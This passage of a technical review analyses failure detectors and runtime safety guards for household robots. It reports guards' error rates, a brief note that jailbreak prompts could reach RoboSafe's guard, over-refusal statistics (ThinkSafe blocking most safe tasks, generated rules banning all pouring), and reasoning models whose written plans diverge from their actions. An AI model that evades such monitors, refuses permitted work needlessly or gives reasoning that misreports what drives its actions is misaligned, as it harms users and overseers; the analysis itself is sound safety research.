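With limits on both errors, an engineer can calculate how far to trust an alarm. If a share p of runs fail, the detector catches at least a share β of failures early, and false alarms affect at most a share α of successful runs, then the probability that an alarm signals a real failure is at least

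pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

In Podolinsky and colleagues' main benchmark, the robot failed in 58% of episodes. With α and β both at 15%, the formula also gives 58%, so the guaranteed probability that an alarm is correct is no higher than the failure rate. With their looser limits of 30% false alarms and 45% early detection, the guaranteed probability rises to 67%. For a robot that fails in only 10% of runs, those same limits would guarantee 14%.

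VLA-TuG's predictions of failure type matter for checking instructions because some types involve doing something other than what was asked. In that benchmark, acting on the wrong object was the most common type, at 37% of failures, and using the wrong destination accounted for another 12%. A robot that picks up the kettle when asked for the pot has not followed its instruction, even if it handles the kettle perfectly. On new tasks, the detector's first choice of failure type was right 25.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. These figures are averages over seven types, after merging rare ones, so that a common type could not dominate the result. The detector's alarm is therefore weak evidence of whether the robot has misread the instruction or only failed to grasp the object.

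### Labels and early warning

SAFE learns from one label per run. If a robot carries a pot correctly for 20 seconds and then drops it, every step of those 20 seconds gets the label "failure". Researchers disagree about how to improve on this, partly because they want different things from a detector.

To train a detector that predicts failures, Podolinsky and colleagues keep the failure label on every step up to the failure time and discard the later steps. They argue that a detector would learn from the later steps what a dropped pot looks like, rather than what comes before a drop. On their main benchmark, three other labelling schemes reduced early detection by 24–50% on average.

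Ma and colleagues want to locate the moment when a failure begins, and they label the steps before it as normal and the later steps as failure. A person has to go through the recordings frame by frame to find that moment, so FailureSpot limits this work in two stages. It first trains the detector on rough labels that software computes from the actions, based on the disagreement between successive predictions and the size of the movements. It then selects the runs on which the detector is least certain, and people annotate only those, up to 15% of the available runs.

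On seven new LIBERO tasks, Ma and colleagues measured how well the score separated failing steps from normal ones. With π0, FailureSpot reached an AUC of 90.5%, compared with 76.6% for SAFE. With OpenVLA, the better version of FailureSpot reached 66.5%, slightly below SAFE's 67.7%. With π0, the detector that learned from the rough labels alone scored 30.7–42.0%, worse than guessing, so the human annotations were needed.

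*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, Hide-and-Seek, that is trained using only the outcome of each run, without annotated failure times. Two training goals help it find the failure. The first requires the detector's highest score in a failed run to exceed its highest score in a successful run by a set margin. The second requires the average score in a failed run to be higher after the score's sharpest rise than before it. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly but drops it beside the bowl, the detector can learn to give the drop a high score without anyone marking when it happened.

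Park and colleagues tested Hide-and-Seek in two simulators and on a physical arm. They report that it was up to 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the best comparable detector, and that its alarms came near the annotated start of the failure. It also ran more than 2,000 times as fast as a vision-language model monitoring the robot.

| Detector | Labels it needs | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|
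| SAFE | The outcome of each run | Early in simulated failures, possibly before people noticed them |
| Hide-and-Seek | The outcome of each run | Near the annotated start of the failure |
| FailureSpot | Failure times for up to 15% of runs, from people | At its most accurate threshold, before the failure on average |
| VLA-TuG | The outcome, failure time and failure type for every run, from Gemini | On new tasks, 27% of failures caught in time at the 15% false-alarm target |

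An average warning time can hide late alarms. If a detector warns ten seconds early in one run and eight seconds late in the next, its alarms are one second early on average, even though the second came too late to help. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore checked each run separately and averaged the share of early alarms over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Sounding an alarm at the start of randomly chosen runs would score 20%. In simulated tests on kinds of movement absent from training, VLA-TuG scored 39.0%, the LSTM version of SAFE 30.1% and FailureSpot 19.6%. The researchers built their own version of FailureSpot because its code was not public, so the original might do better. On new tasks with a physical robot, VLA-TuG scored 25.8% and SAFE 25.1%.

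### Whether acting on an alarm helps

An early alarm is useful only if someone or something can respond to it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this by trying different responses from the same moment in a run. They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on simulated LIBERO tasks and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps. From each of thousands of these saved points, they finished the run several times, either letting the policy continue or first using a fixed recovery routine that paused the arm, released any object it was holding and moved the arm back. The 1,562 original runs, of which 262 failed, produced 128,340 reruns.

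OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on a version of the benchmark with altered scenes. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of those failures included a saved point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use the recovery routine. In the other 32, neither continuing nor the recovery routine had an even chance at any saved point, no matter how early the alarm came.

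The routine could also do harm. When the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements, the robot could recover from 51 of 87 failures by continuing, but from only 41 by using the routine. The right time to raise an alarm therefore depends on what the robot will do after it.

The simplest response to a warning is to stop, reset the scene and start again. This saves the time that a failing run would have wasted, but a false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. To compare the two, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful run, then calculated the false-alarm rate at which stopping is no better than never intervening.

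For a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress, their figures give this result over 1,000 attempts:

- 137 attempts fail, and the monitor catches 120 of them, on average 87 steps before the time limit. That saves time worth about 11 resets.
- 863 attempts would succeed, and the monitor stops 63 of them. Each mistake costs about 1.24 resets, including the replacement attempt, for a total of 78.

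The monitor wasted far more than it saved. Its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, but it needed a rate of about 1% to break even. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would waste more than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0–3.3%, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came.

The researchers also checked whether common measures of accuracy and timing would have predicted this. Five monitors, including two built like SAFE, passed 61 of 75 such tests. But when the researchers allowed for similarities among tasks, no monitor reliably reduced the cost in any of 15 comparisons with never intervening. Some did better where failures were common, and a SAFE-style detector had a lower cost in three of six tests on the weakened policies. Using the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still gave no reliable benefit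 on the two main benchmarks.

These results depend on how much harm a failure does. Every failed run in the study ended at the time limit, so an undetected failure wasted time but broke nothing. In a kitchen, a failure might spill boiling soup. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and a timely alarm prevented that damage, the progress monitor's break-even false-alarm rate would be about 11% by the same formula, and its actual rate of 7.25% would be acceptable.

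### Failing a task and breaking a rule

All of these detectors learn from whether the robot completed its task. If a robot heats the soup but leaves the burner on, its run counts as a success, so the detector learns to give that behaviour a low failure score. If the run is also in the calibration set, it helps set the threshold for normal operation. VLA-TuG's ten failure types include dropping an object, missing a grasp and running out of time, but none of them covers breaking a standing rule.

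The opposite error, an alarm when the robot does the right thing, is just as likely. Suppose a robot follows its rule by stopping with its hand near the microwave because there is a steel bowl inside. Ma and colleagues' annotators would mark the pause as a failure because the robot is no longer making progress. A detector trained on such labels could raise an alarm, and a recovery routine might then push the robot to continue.

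Fan and colleagues found breaches in 58% of failed runs and 22% of successful ones. If those rates held for a robot that failed one run in ten, 1,000 runs would include 58 failures with a breach and 198 successes with one. A perfect failure detector would flag all 100 failures and none of the successes, so it would catch only 23% of the runs with a breach, and 42 of its 100 alarms would be for runs in which the robot broke no limit.

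Engineers could train SAFE's network to predict rule breaches instead of task failure, for example by labelling each run by whether a burner stayed on too long. They would need many recorded breaches of each rule, and a person or a rule monitor to identify them. The detector might then learn to warn of a breach before it happened, but its alarms would still be estimates, and its false-alarm limit would apply only to runs like those in its calibration set.

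## Rule-based, learned and combined guards compared

A guard has to assess an action before its outcome is known. Suppose a user says "heat the soup", and the planner proposes putting a steel bowl in the microwave and turning it on. The robot could carry out both steps flawlessly, so a failure detector would find no failure to report. A guard that enforces a rule against metal in the microwave has to detect that this bowl makes an ordinary action dangerous.

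AgentSpec uses rules written in advance, ThinkSafe asks a model to judge each action, and RoboSafe has a model write new rules while the robot works. All three supervise planners, not vision-language-action models (VLAs).

### Three guards for a steel bowl

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a *trigger* (when to apply it), a *check* (what has to be true) and an *enforcement* (what the guard then does). A rule for the steel bowl could look like this:

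```
rule @no_metal_in_microwave
trigger turn on
check is_microwave
      contains_metal
enforce stop
end
```

Each line of the check is a predicate, in practice a short Python function. If both predicates are true when the planner proposes "turn on", the guard stops the run. A rule can also require the user to confirm, prompt the language model to reconsider, or trigger a set action such as turning off a burner. Someone still has to record or detect what the bowl is made of.

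ThinkSafe, the GPT-4 filter that Yin and colleagues placed between the planner and the controller, has no written rules. It ends the run if GPT-4 classifies a planned step as unsafe. Even without a rule about microwaves, it may flag a plan to put steel in one, but it may also wrongly flag a ceramic bowl.

*RoboSafe* (2025) combines the two ideas. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges the situation, but it has to express its judgement as predicates that an ordinary program can run. For each proposed action, the guard reasons *forward* about dangers in the present scene:

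1. The model lists the visible objects with their states and materials.
2. The software retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of earlier ones. Similarity of the action counts for 60% of the match and similarity of the situation for 40%.
3. Using those cases as examples, the model reasons about the action and writes predicates in Python.
4. A Python interpreter runs the predicates, and the guard blocks the action if any of them detects a risk.

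The guard then adds the new case to its memory if the predicates ran without errors. A predicate can run without errors and still be wrong, so a mistaken one could become an example for later predicates.

RoboSafe also reasons *backward*, checking recent actions against rules about their order. At the start of the task, the model derives these rules from the instruction. Each rule is one of three types.

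| Type | What it requires | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | An earlier action must already have happened | Take the fork out before turning the microwave on |
| Obligation | A later action must follow within a set number of steps | Turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on |
| Adjacency | The response must be the very next action | Close the fridge immediately after taking out the milk |

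If the robot is about to break one of these rules, the guard inserts the missing action into the plan, and the robot continues with its task. A guard that can only end the run would leave the stove burner on.

### The tasks in SafeAgentBench

Tests of all three guards used SafeAgentBench, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues. Its 750 tasks consist of 300 detailed hazardous tasks, 300 safe counterparts, 100 hazardous tasks described at several levels of abstraction, and 50 long tasks with a safety requirement. In one pair of detailed tasks, the robot fills a mug with water and pours it over either a laptop or a houseplant. The actions are the same, so a guard has to check the target to tell the hazardous task from the safe one.

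The abstract tasks show why a planner's own caution may not be enough. One has four wordings, ranging from "Causing harm to property" to "Placing eggs in the microwave and turning it on". A GPT-4 planner called ReAct refused 48% of the most abstract wordings but only 19% of the most concrete ones. Someone who asks for something dangerous by mistake is likely to use concrete wording.

The benchmark scores a task either by using a program to check the final state of the simulator or by having GPT-4 read the plan and judge whether it would work. The simulator, AI2-THOR, has no "wet" state, so the first method cannot detect whether water reached the laptop. The two methods can give very different results. For the planner ProgPrompt, the rate of completed hazards was 51% by the simulator's state and 68% by GPT-4's judgement. For another planner, Lota-Bench, it was 60% by the simulator's state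 and 38% by GPT-4's judgement. People agreed with GPT-4's judgements in 90–92% of cases.

### Why AgentSpec has two very different results

Wang and colleagues report that with AgentSpec, their robot completed none of the hazardous instructions on this benchmark. Without it, the robot completed between 0% and 79% of them, depending on the type of hazard. AgentSpec reduced success on safe tasks only from 58.62% to 54.26%.

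*RoboSafe* retested AgentSpec with three planners running on GPT-4o. On average, AgentSpec blocked the action and gave the correct reason (an *accurate refusal*) for only 25.33% of the hazardous tasks. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the robot completed the hazardous task, which is an easier test for a guard to pass.

But the stricter metric explains little of the gap. The second team also measured how often the robot carried out the hazardous task. With AgentSpec, the average was 66.22%, while Wang and colleagues' comparable figure was zero.

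The robots also differed in skill. Without a guard, the planners in the second test completed 96.22% of safe tasks, compared with 58.62% for Wang and colleagues' robot. A less capable robot fails more of the hazardous tasks on its own, leaving fewer for the guard to stop. For example, Wang and colleagues' robot completed none of the hazardous tasks involving liquid and spill damage without AgentSpec. But it completed 79% of those involving breakage without a guard, and AgentSpec's rules stopped all of these.

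Task selection could also explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues' rules covered 250 hazardous cases, while SafeAgentBench has 300 detailed hazards. If the second test included 50 tasks that the rules did not cover, those tasks could account for at most 17 percentage points of the difference.

The most likely remaining cause is the rules. Wang and colleagues wrote 12 rules by hand, using detailed descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. One of them, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of permitted objects, covers 96 of the 250 cases, so a rule set without it could miss more than a third of the hazards. *RoboSafe* does not specify which rules its researchers gave AgentSpec or who wrote them, so they may have tested what was effectively a different guard.

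Wang and colleagues' result therefore shows that their language can express rules for hazards that the rule-writer has studied. They report that, to limit overfitting, they developed the rules on a tenth of the hazardous cases and tested them on the rest. But both parts came from the same benchmark and covered the same ten types of hazard. To judge how well AgentSpec would protect a particular kitchen, a buyer would need to see its rules.

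### Rules that a model writes in advance

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model write AgentSpec rules. They gave it ten safety guidelines drawn from the benchmark, three sample rules and 25 hazardous cases. It wrote ten rules, which they tested on the other 225 cases.

They report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, but they use these terms confusingly. *Recall* normally means the share of hazards that a guard stops, and *precision* the share of its blocks that are justified. The text also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would make it the recall.

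The arithmetic supports that reading. A rate of 95.56% corresponds to 215 of 225 cases. If the rules had also blocked 88 safe tasks, 215 of the 303 blocks, or 70.96%, would have been justified. The rules would then have missed few hazards but blocked many harmless tasks. However, the researchers also attribute the 70.96% to missed hazards, so it is unclear whether the rules missed 4% of hazards or 29%.

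Generated rules can ban safe actions or miss dangerous ones. For example, o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a rule that banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. Another rule was supposed to keep unsuitable objects off the stove, but it didn't cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine.

The same happened with traffic rules. In eight simulated scenarios, rules adapted by people kept a self-driving car within the law every time, while o1's rules did so in five. One of o1's rules limited the car's speed in fog or rain only when the car was in the fast lane. Its rule for avoiding collisions made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the human rule adjusted the car's following distance.

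A person can at least read these rules before the robot starts work and remove the ban on pouring. o1 is an old model, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

### What RoboSafe gained on short tasks

These are the averages over the three planners in *RoboSafe*'s comparison.

| Guard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Hazards refused for the right reason | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
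| None | 84.11% | 2.33% | 96.22% |
| AgentSpec | 66.22% | 25.33% | 91.22% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.56% | 86.67% | 24.11% |
| RoboSafe | 4.78% | 89.89% | 89.00% |

ThinkSafe stopped nearly as many hazards as RoboSafe did. *RoboSafe* claims 36.8% fewer hazardous actions than leading alternatives, which matches the relative drop from ThinkSafe's 7.56% to RoboSafe's 4.78%. The absolute difference is less than three percentage points. RoboSafe's main advantage over ThinkSafe was on safe tasks, where ThinkSafe prevented the robot from completing three out of four.

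Yin and colleagues found a smaller problem in their own tests of ThinkSafe. With it, most of the planners rejected more than 70% of hazardous tasks, but also more than 40% of safe ones.

Suppose again that 10 of every 1,000 requests to a kitchen robot are hazardous, and that the averages in the table apply.

| Guard | Hazardous requests carried out (of 10) | Harmless requests completed (of 990) | Harmless requests lost per hazard prevented |
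|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 953 | – |
| AgentSpec | 6.6 | 903 | 28 |
| ThinkSafe | 0.8 | 239 | 93 |
| RoboSafe | 0.5 | 881 | 9 |

Losing nine harmless tasks would be worthwhile to prevent one fire, but perhaps not to prevent one broken mug. At 20 requests a day, a hazardous action would still get past RoboSafe about once every three and a half months.

The losses would probably be smaller in an ordinary kitchen. SafeAgentBench's safe tasks resemble its hazardous ones, but many of a real user's requests look nothing like a hazard.

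RoboSafe also had some help from the benchmark. Its memory started with eight examples generated from SafeAgentBench tasks that the researchers had set aside for training. They mention giving eight examples to only one of the four rival guards, GuardAgent, which was built for software agents. The researchers also compared different models and different weightings for the memory search. The best settings' scores match RoboSafe's main results for ProgPrompt, so the researchers apparently chose the settings using the same tasks on which they reported its performance. A fairer test would use another benchmark with new hazards and leave the settings unchanged.

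Under adversarial prompts, known as *jailbreaks*, robots guarded by RoboSafe carried out 5.22% of the hazardous tasks. Unguarded robots carried out 86.89%, barely more than the 84.11% they carried out without jailbreaks. The jailbreaks made little difference because the planners already accepted nearly all the hazardous tasks.

The researchers say RoboSafe resists jailbreaks because it relies on observations and past actions, which a jailbreak does not change. But the guard also uses the user's instruction when it searches its memory and derives rules about the order of actions. A prompt aimed at the guard could therefore reach it, whereas the model that writes RoboGuard's constraints never receives the user's instruction.

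### Long tasks with a deadline

The stove rule comes from one of the benchmark's 50 long tasks, in which the robot cooks a potato and then waters a houseplant. RoboSafe helped with these long tasks, but the planners still didn't complete most of them safely. With RoboSafe, they produced a safe plan for 36.67% of the tasks and completed 32.00% safely, compared with 10.00% and 8.00% without a guard.

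AgentSpec had almost no effect, with safe plans for 9.33% of tasks. Its predicates can read the trace, so an engineer could write a rule that turns off a burner after two steps. The low score suggests that this test included no such rule.

ThinkSafe reduced the share of safe plans to 6.00%. The researchers blame its tendency to block harmless steps, which can end a long task early. It also cannot add a missing "turn off" step.

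The unguarded planners did much better in Yin and colleagues' tests than in *RoboSafe*'s. ProgPrompt completed 50% of the long tasks safely for Yin and colleagues, but its safe-planning rate in *RoboSafe*'s test was 14%. Yin and colleagues gave the planner the safety requirement along with the task. Some of *RoboSafe*'s printed examples, such as "Turn on stove knob, then pick up a knife to slice an apple," contain no such requirement. If the planners never received the deadline, *RoboSafe* tested whether they could work out that a rule was needed, while Yin and colleagues tested whether they could follow a stated rule.

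Yin and colleagues also raised the safe completion rate without adding a guard, from 50% to 84%, by giving ProgPrompt a reasoning process, a set of skills and scene descriptions from other planners. KARMA, a planner with short-term and long-term memory, reached 70%. When a robot has been told the rule, improving the planner may help more than adding a guard.

Their scores also separate unsafe completions from unfinished tasks. The original ProgPrompt completed 50% of the long tasks safely and 23% unsafely, and left 27% unfinished. *RoboSafe*'s safe-planning rate combines unsafe and unfinished tasks, so it does not show how often the guard failed to enforce a deadline and how often the planner was unable to do the task.

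### Physical trials and running time

The physical tests of RoboSafe consist of two tasks on a small robotic arm. In one, the arm had picked up a knife and was about to swing it. In the other, it had lifted a wooden cube and was about to drop it on a person lying down. The guard stopped the arm both times. RoboSafe reports no success rate over repeated physical trials and no physical tests on harmless tasks, so these demonstrations show that the guard can run on a physical robot but not how often it makes mistakes.

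They also report a running time of 0.15 seconds for checking and carrying out an action. The unguarded planner took 0.13 seconds, which leaves 0.02 seconds for the guard. In that time, a large vision-language model would have to examine a camera image, list the objects and write code, which normally takes far longer, especially over the internet.

The times for the other guards also look wrong if they include calls to a model. ThinkSafe, which consults a model at every step, took 0.15 seconds too. AgentSpec was slowest at 0.23 seconds, although Wang and colleagues report averages of 1.11 milliseconds for checking its predicates and 9.82 seconds for a complete run of their robot. The 0.15 seconds probably covers running code that the model had already written.

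A delay of a few seconds would be acceptable before a robot turns on a microwave, but not while its arm is moving near a person.

### Learning constraints and forecasting breaches

Language models can also supply a guard's logic. In LogicGuard, for example, a model proposes constraints in temporal logic. These constraints can contain the same mistakes as translated rules, such as a missing deadline in the stove rule.

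Pro2Guard, from the group behind AgentSpec, tries to act before a breach occurs. It uses a *Markov chain*, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. Suppose that past runs of a kitchen robot gave these probabilities:

- when the burner has been on for one step, it stays on for a second step 10% of the time;
- when it has been on for two steps, it stays on for a third 40% of the time, which breaks the rule.

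After the first step with the burner on, the forecast probability of a breach is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. If the burner is still on at the second step, it rises to 40%. An ordinary monitor would return "inconclusive" at both points. A guard that acts when the probability exceeds 20% would turn the burner off after the second step. In six out of ten of those cases, the robot would have turned the burner off anyway, so the intervention would be unnecessary but would do little harm.

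The forecast depends on which details the state includes. In this example, the state omits the position of the robot's hand, so the probability is 40% whether the hand is on the knob or the robot is across the room. Adding the hand's position would make the forecast more useful, but would require more past runs to estimate the extra probabilities. The forecasts could also become wrong when someone updates the planner, because the probabilities describe the old planner.

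### Checking after the action has started

The guards above mostly decide whether an action may begin. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a *runtime governance layer* that also supervises the action once it is under way. The robot's planner sends every request to this layer, which has separate components for several jobs:

- checking whether the robot has permission to use a skill in its present environment;
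- checking the details of the request, and if necessary allowing it with a lower speed or force;
- watching the action for breaches and failures;
- choosing a response, such as pausing, retrying or returning to a safe position;
- asking a person for approval and recording each decision.

In a kitchen, the layer might let the robot carry a hot pot at reduced speed, then pause it when someone enters. A guard that checked only the original request could not respond to the person entering.

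Qin and colleagues tested the layer in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. They compared it with several alternatives, including their own reconstructions of RoboGuard and AutoRT, which filters proposed robot tasks through a written "constitution". Both reconstructions check requests only before the action starts.

| Measure | No guard | The two reconstructions | Full governance layer |
|---|---|---|---|
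| Unauthorised requests intercepted | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Breaches detected during an action | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe actions that continued | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries from failure | 33.4% | 32.0–38.3% | 90.7% |

The full layer and the reconstructions have the same 96.2% because they share the software that checks requests. The zeros in the second row also follow from the design, since a guard that stops checking once an action begins cannot detect a later breach.

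The 61.3% figure is little evidence of how well the layer would detect breaches on a real robot. The researchers assigned each of four types of environment a *sensitivity* of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. When a breach occurred, the software used that number as the probability that the watcher would detect it. The four values average 0.60, so the result mostly reflects the values the researchers chose.

Qin and colleagues acknowledged this concern and repeated the test at a range of sensitivities. Detection rose from 0% to 96.4% as they raised the sensitivity from 0 to 1. They interpret this as a real trade-off between missed breaches and false alarms, but they report no false-alarm rates for these runs. Their formula predicts 60% detection at a sensitivity of 0.6, but the simulation gave 46.9%.

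The layer was worst at detecting people who came too close, with a detection rate of 24.8%, compared with 73.5% for excessive speed. The watcher took human proximity into account only in the environment meant to be shared with people. That might be reasonable in an empty laboratory, but a home robot would need the correct setting whenever a visitor arrived.

The layer rejected none of the 493 authorised requests. The researchers attribute this to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect some mistaken rejections in practice. They have not yet tested the layer on a physical robot.

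The experiment does show how the layer's parts depend on each other. When the researchers removed the watcher, the layer still intercepted 97.2% of unauthorised requests but detected no breaches during actions. When they removed the recovery component, successful recoveries fell from 93.0% to 31.1%. A kitchen robot that notices its burner is still on also needs a way to turn it off. If the layer crashes, it halts all actions by default, which would stop the robot's arm but leave the burner on.

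### Unlisted objects and readable rules

The HomeGuard paper, which describes another guard for household robots, argues against relying on hand-written predicates. AgentSpec's pouring rule illustrates the difficulty. Its predicate permits pouring only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. If nobody has added soup bowls to the list, the guard will stop the robot from serving soup. A list of forbidden objects would instead let the robot pour water over any appliance that nobody had thought to include.

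The number of combinations makes this worse. Whether an object is safe to heat can depend on its material, its contents and the appliance, as with the kettle full of wine. A model that examines the scene can consider combinations that no rule covers, but ThinkSafe's results show the drawbacks of leaving the whole decision to such a model.

On the other hand, a named rule is easy to audit. When the pouring rule stops the robot, the log can record the rule's name and the object missing from the list. An engineer can add "bowl" to the list, rerun the old cases and see which verdicts change. The owner can also read the rule before the robot enters the kitchen. If ThinkSafe stops the same action, the engineer has GPT-4's answer but no line of code to correct.

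RoboSafe's predicates fall between rule-based and learned guards. An investigator can read the code that blocked an action and run it again on the recorded observations. But the model wrote that code moments before the action, so nobody could have approved it in advance, and the model might write something different the next time. The code also depends on the model's description of the scene. If the model listed a steel bowl as ceramic, a correct predicate would let the microwave start, and rerunning it would give the same wrong answer. The investigator would need the original camera image to find the mistake.

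## What the model says and what its internal states show

The text a robot's network writes before the robot moves may not affect the movement. Suppose a kitchen robot puts a steel bowl in the microwave just after its network wrote, "The bowl is ceramic. Put it in the microwave and turn it on." Engineers might conclude that they should improve how the robot recognises materials. But if the network would have produced the same movements whatever it wrote, more accurate text would not prevent the next accident.

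*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its action. Researchers study it by comparing the stated reasoning with the action, or by changing that reasoning to see whether the action changes. They can also examine the network's activations, the internal numbers that failure detectors such as SAFE use.

### VLAs that write a plan before they move

A *reasoning VLA* writes text before it outputs movements. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built one by fine-tuning π0 on LIBERO recordings that Gemini 2.5 Pro had divided into steps, with a description of each step. The VLA's text lists all the steps of the task, the steps already done and the next step, such as "pick up the pot". The VLA then outputs movements until it switches back to writing and updates the text.

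In training, the network learns to reproduce Gemini's descriptions and the recorded movements. Neither goal tests whether a movement achieves what the description says. The network also receives the camera image and the instruction when it chooses a movement, so it can learn to rely on those and ignore the description, much as many VLAs ignore a changed instruction in a familiar scene.

Wu and colleagues define the *embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap* as the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the movements that follow it. ("Chain of thought" means reasoning that a model writes out.) In their example, the plan is to pick up a can of soup, but the gripper takes the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, one version of the VLA always wrote a correct plan, and most failures came from the movements.

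The gap measures whether the text matches what happens, not whether the text caused it. Even if the text fully determined the movement, there would be a gap if the can slipped out of the gripper. There would be no gap if the network ignored the text and picked up the soup only because it always did so in that scene.

### Keeping only the actions that match the plan

Wu and colleagues try to close the gap while the robot works, using a method called SEAL. Each time the network writes a new plan step, the software does four things:

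1. It samples up to ten action sequences from the VLA, each lasting until the VLA would next write text.
2. It runs each sequence in a separate copy of the simulator to predict the result.
3. It gives GPT-4o the first image of the run, the predicted final image and the plan step, and asks whether the result fulfils the step.
4. It carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

Sampling helps because a VLA that usually fails at a step may occasionally succeed. If each sequence independently has a probability p of achieving the step, the chance that at least one of K sequences does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.3 and ten sequences, the chance is 97%.

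GPT-4o then has to recognise a good sequence. Suppose it approves 95% of good sequences and 10% of bad ones. With p = 0.3, about 80% of the sequences it approves would be good. With p = 0.05, only a third would be, so the check would be least reliable when the VLA rarely produces good sequences, which is also when it is most needed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o makes mistakes, particularly about fine contact between the gripper and an object. The method also cannot help when none of the sampled sequences is good.

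All their tests ran in simulation, with 50 trials per task:

- On familiar tasks, the robot succeeded in 94–97% of trials with SEAL, and they report that the check improved success by 8%.
- On tasks that combined familiar movements in new ways, such as putting a different pair of items in a basket, SEAL did up to 15% better than comparable methods.
- When they changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, success with SEAL was only 45%, but that was over 17% better than the next-best method.

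These are best-case results, because the simulator could predict the outcome of each sequence very accurately. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and Wu and colleagues tested neither.

SEAL compares the outcome with the robot's own plan, not with the instruction or a standing rule. If the robot planned to put the steel bowl in the microwave, the software would look for a sequence that did so. GPT-4o receives only the start of the run and the predicted end of the sequence, so it could approve a sequence that broke the stove rule by leaving the burner on for three steps before turning it off.

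SEAL's software discards sequences that don't match the plan, so agreement between plan and outcome no longer suggests that the text guided the VLA.

### Cutting the reasoning short

An experimenter can test whether the text matters by interrupting it. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a VLA that writes a longer text before every action, in which it restates the task, plans, names the current subtask, describes the next movement and lists the visible objects. Each action took about five seconds in simulation. The paper's method cuts this delay to as little as 0.7 seconds by reusing text from earlier moments, so some of the text may be slightly out of date.

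To find out how much the actions depended on the text, they defined a measure called *action faithfulness*. They stop the text after i reasoning steps and make the VLA output an action Aᵢ immediately. They then compare it with A, the action that follows the full text:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. A high score means the missing text would have changed the action.

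In this invented example, two robots write the same text, and then each moves its hand 6 cm left and 2 cm down.

| Text written before the cut | Robot A's action | Robot A's score | Robot B's action | Robot B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 cm left | 5 + 2 = 7 | 6 cm left, 1 cm down | 1 |
| Plan | 3 cm left | 3 + 2 = 5 | 6 cm left, 2 cm down | 0 |
| Plan and subtask | 6 cm left | 2 | 6 cm left, 2 cm down | 0 |
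| Everything | 6 cm left, 2 cm down | 0 | 6 cm left, 2 cm down | 0 |

Robot A's text affects its actions. Robot B's network produces almost the same action without any text, so reading the text would reveal little about what caused it.

Duan and colleagues measured these scores over 1,000 steps on LIBERO tasks. Their faster method scored about as high as the original VLA at most cut-off points. The fastest variant, which keeps acting while the text updates in the background, generally scored lower but completed 77.5% of its tasks, compared with 70.3% for the original. So a robot can get better at its tasks while its actions depend less on what it writes.

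When the VLA wrote no reasoning, the score was notably low and its action was fairly close to the one it would have produced after the full text, as with Robot B. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because the VLA was developed from OpenVLA, which acts without writing anything first.

Cutting the text off partway changed the action more. But part of that change may be a reaction to an unusual input, as with blank instructions. The measure also doesn't show that the action follows from what the text means. A stricter test would be to replace the plan with a different complete one, such as "pick up the spoon", and check whether the hand goes to the spoon.

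### When the plan matches the action but misdescribes the scene

If a network writes that a steel bowl is ceramic and then puts it in the microwave, its action matches its plan. In July 2026, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues argued in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that such agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They studied driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre and name it, then predict the car's path.

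They divided this process into five checks and had Gemini 3.1 Pro apply them to about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany. The table compares three versions of one model. The first learned from annotated examples. The second also received rewards for predicting paths close to the recorded ones. The third received those rewards and others from Pinocchio, a smaller model trained to imitate Gemini's judgements.

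| Check | Examples only | Rewards for accurate paths | Rewards for accurate paths and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description matches the scene | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| The justification follows from the description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| The named manoeuvre follows from the justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| The path matches the named manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| The path matches the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
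| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

In the second version, the path matched the named manoeuvre in 73.6% of cases, and the description was wrong in 48.3%. These figures add up to 121.9%, so in at least 21.9% of cases the path matched the manoeuvre but the description was wrong. A checker that compared only the manoeuvre with the path would have passed these cases.

Gemini's judgements were fairly reliable. They matched the majority of four human annotators on 87–95% of 100 examples, depending on the check. But Pinocchio learned from Gemini's labels, and Gemini also scored the final results, so some of the third version's improvement may come from producing text that Gemini tends to score highly. The third version's paths were also about 4% less accurate than the second's.

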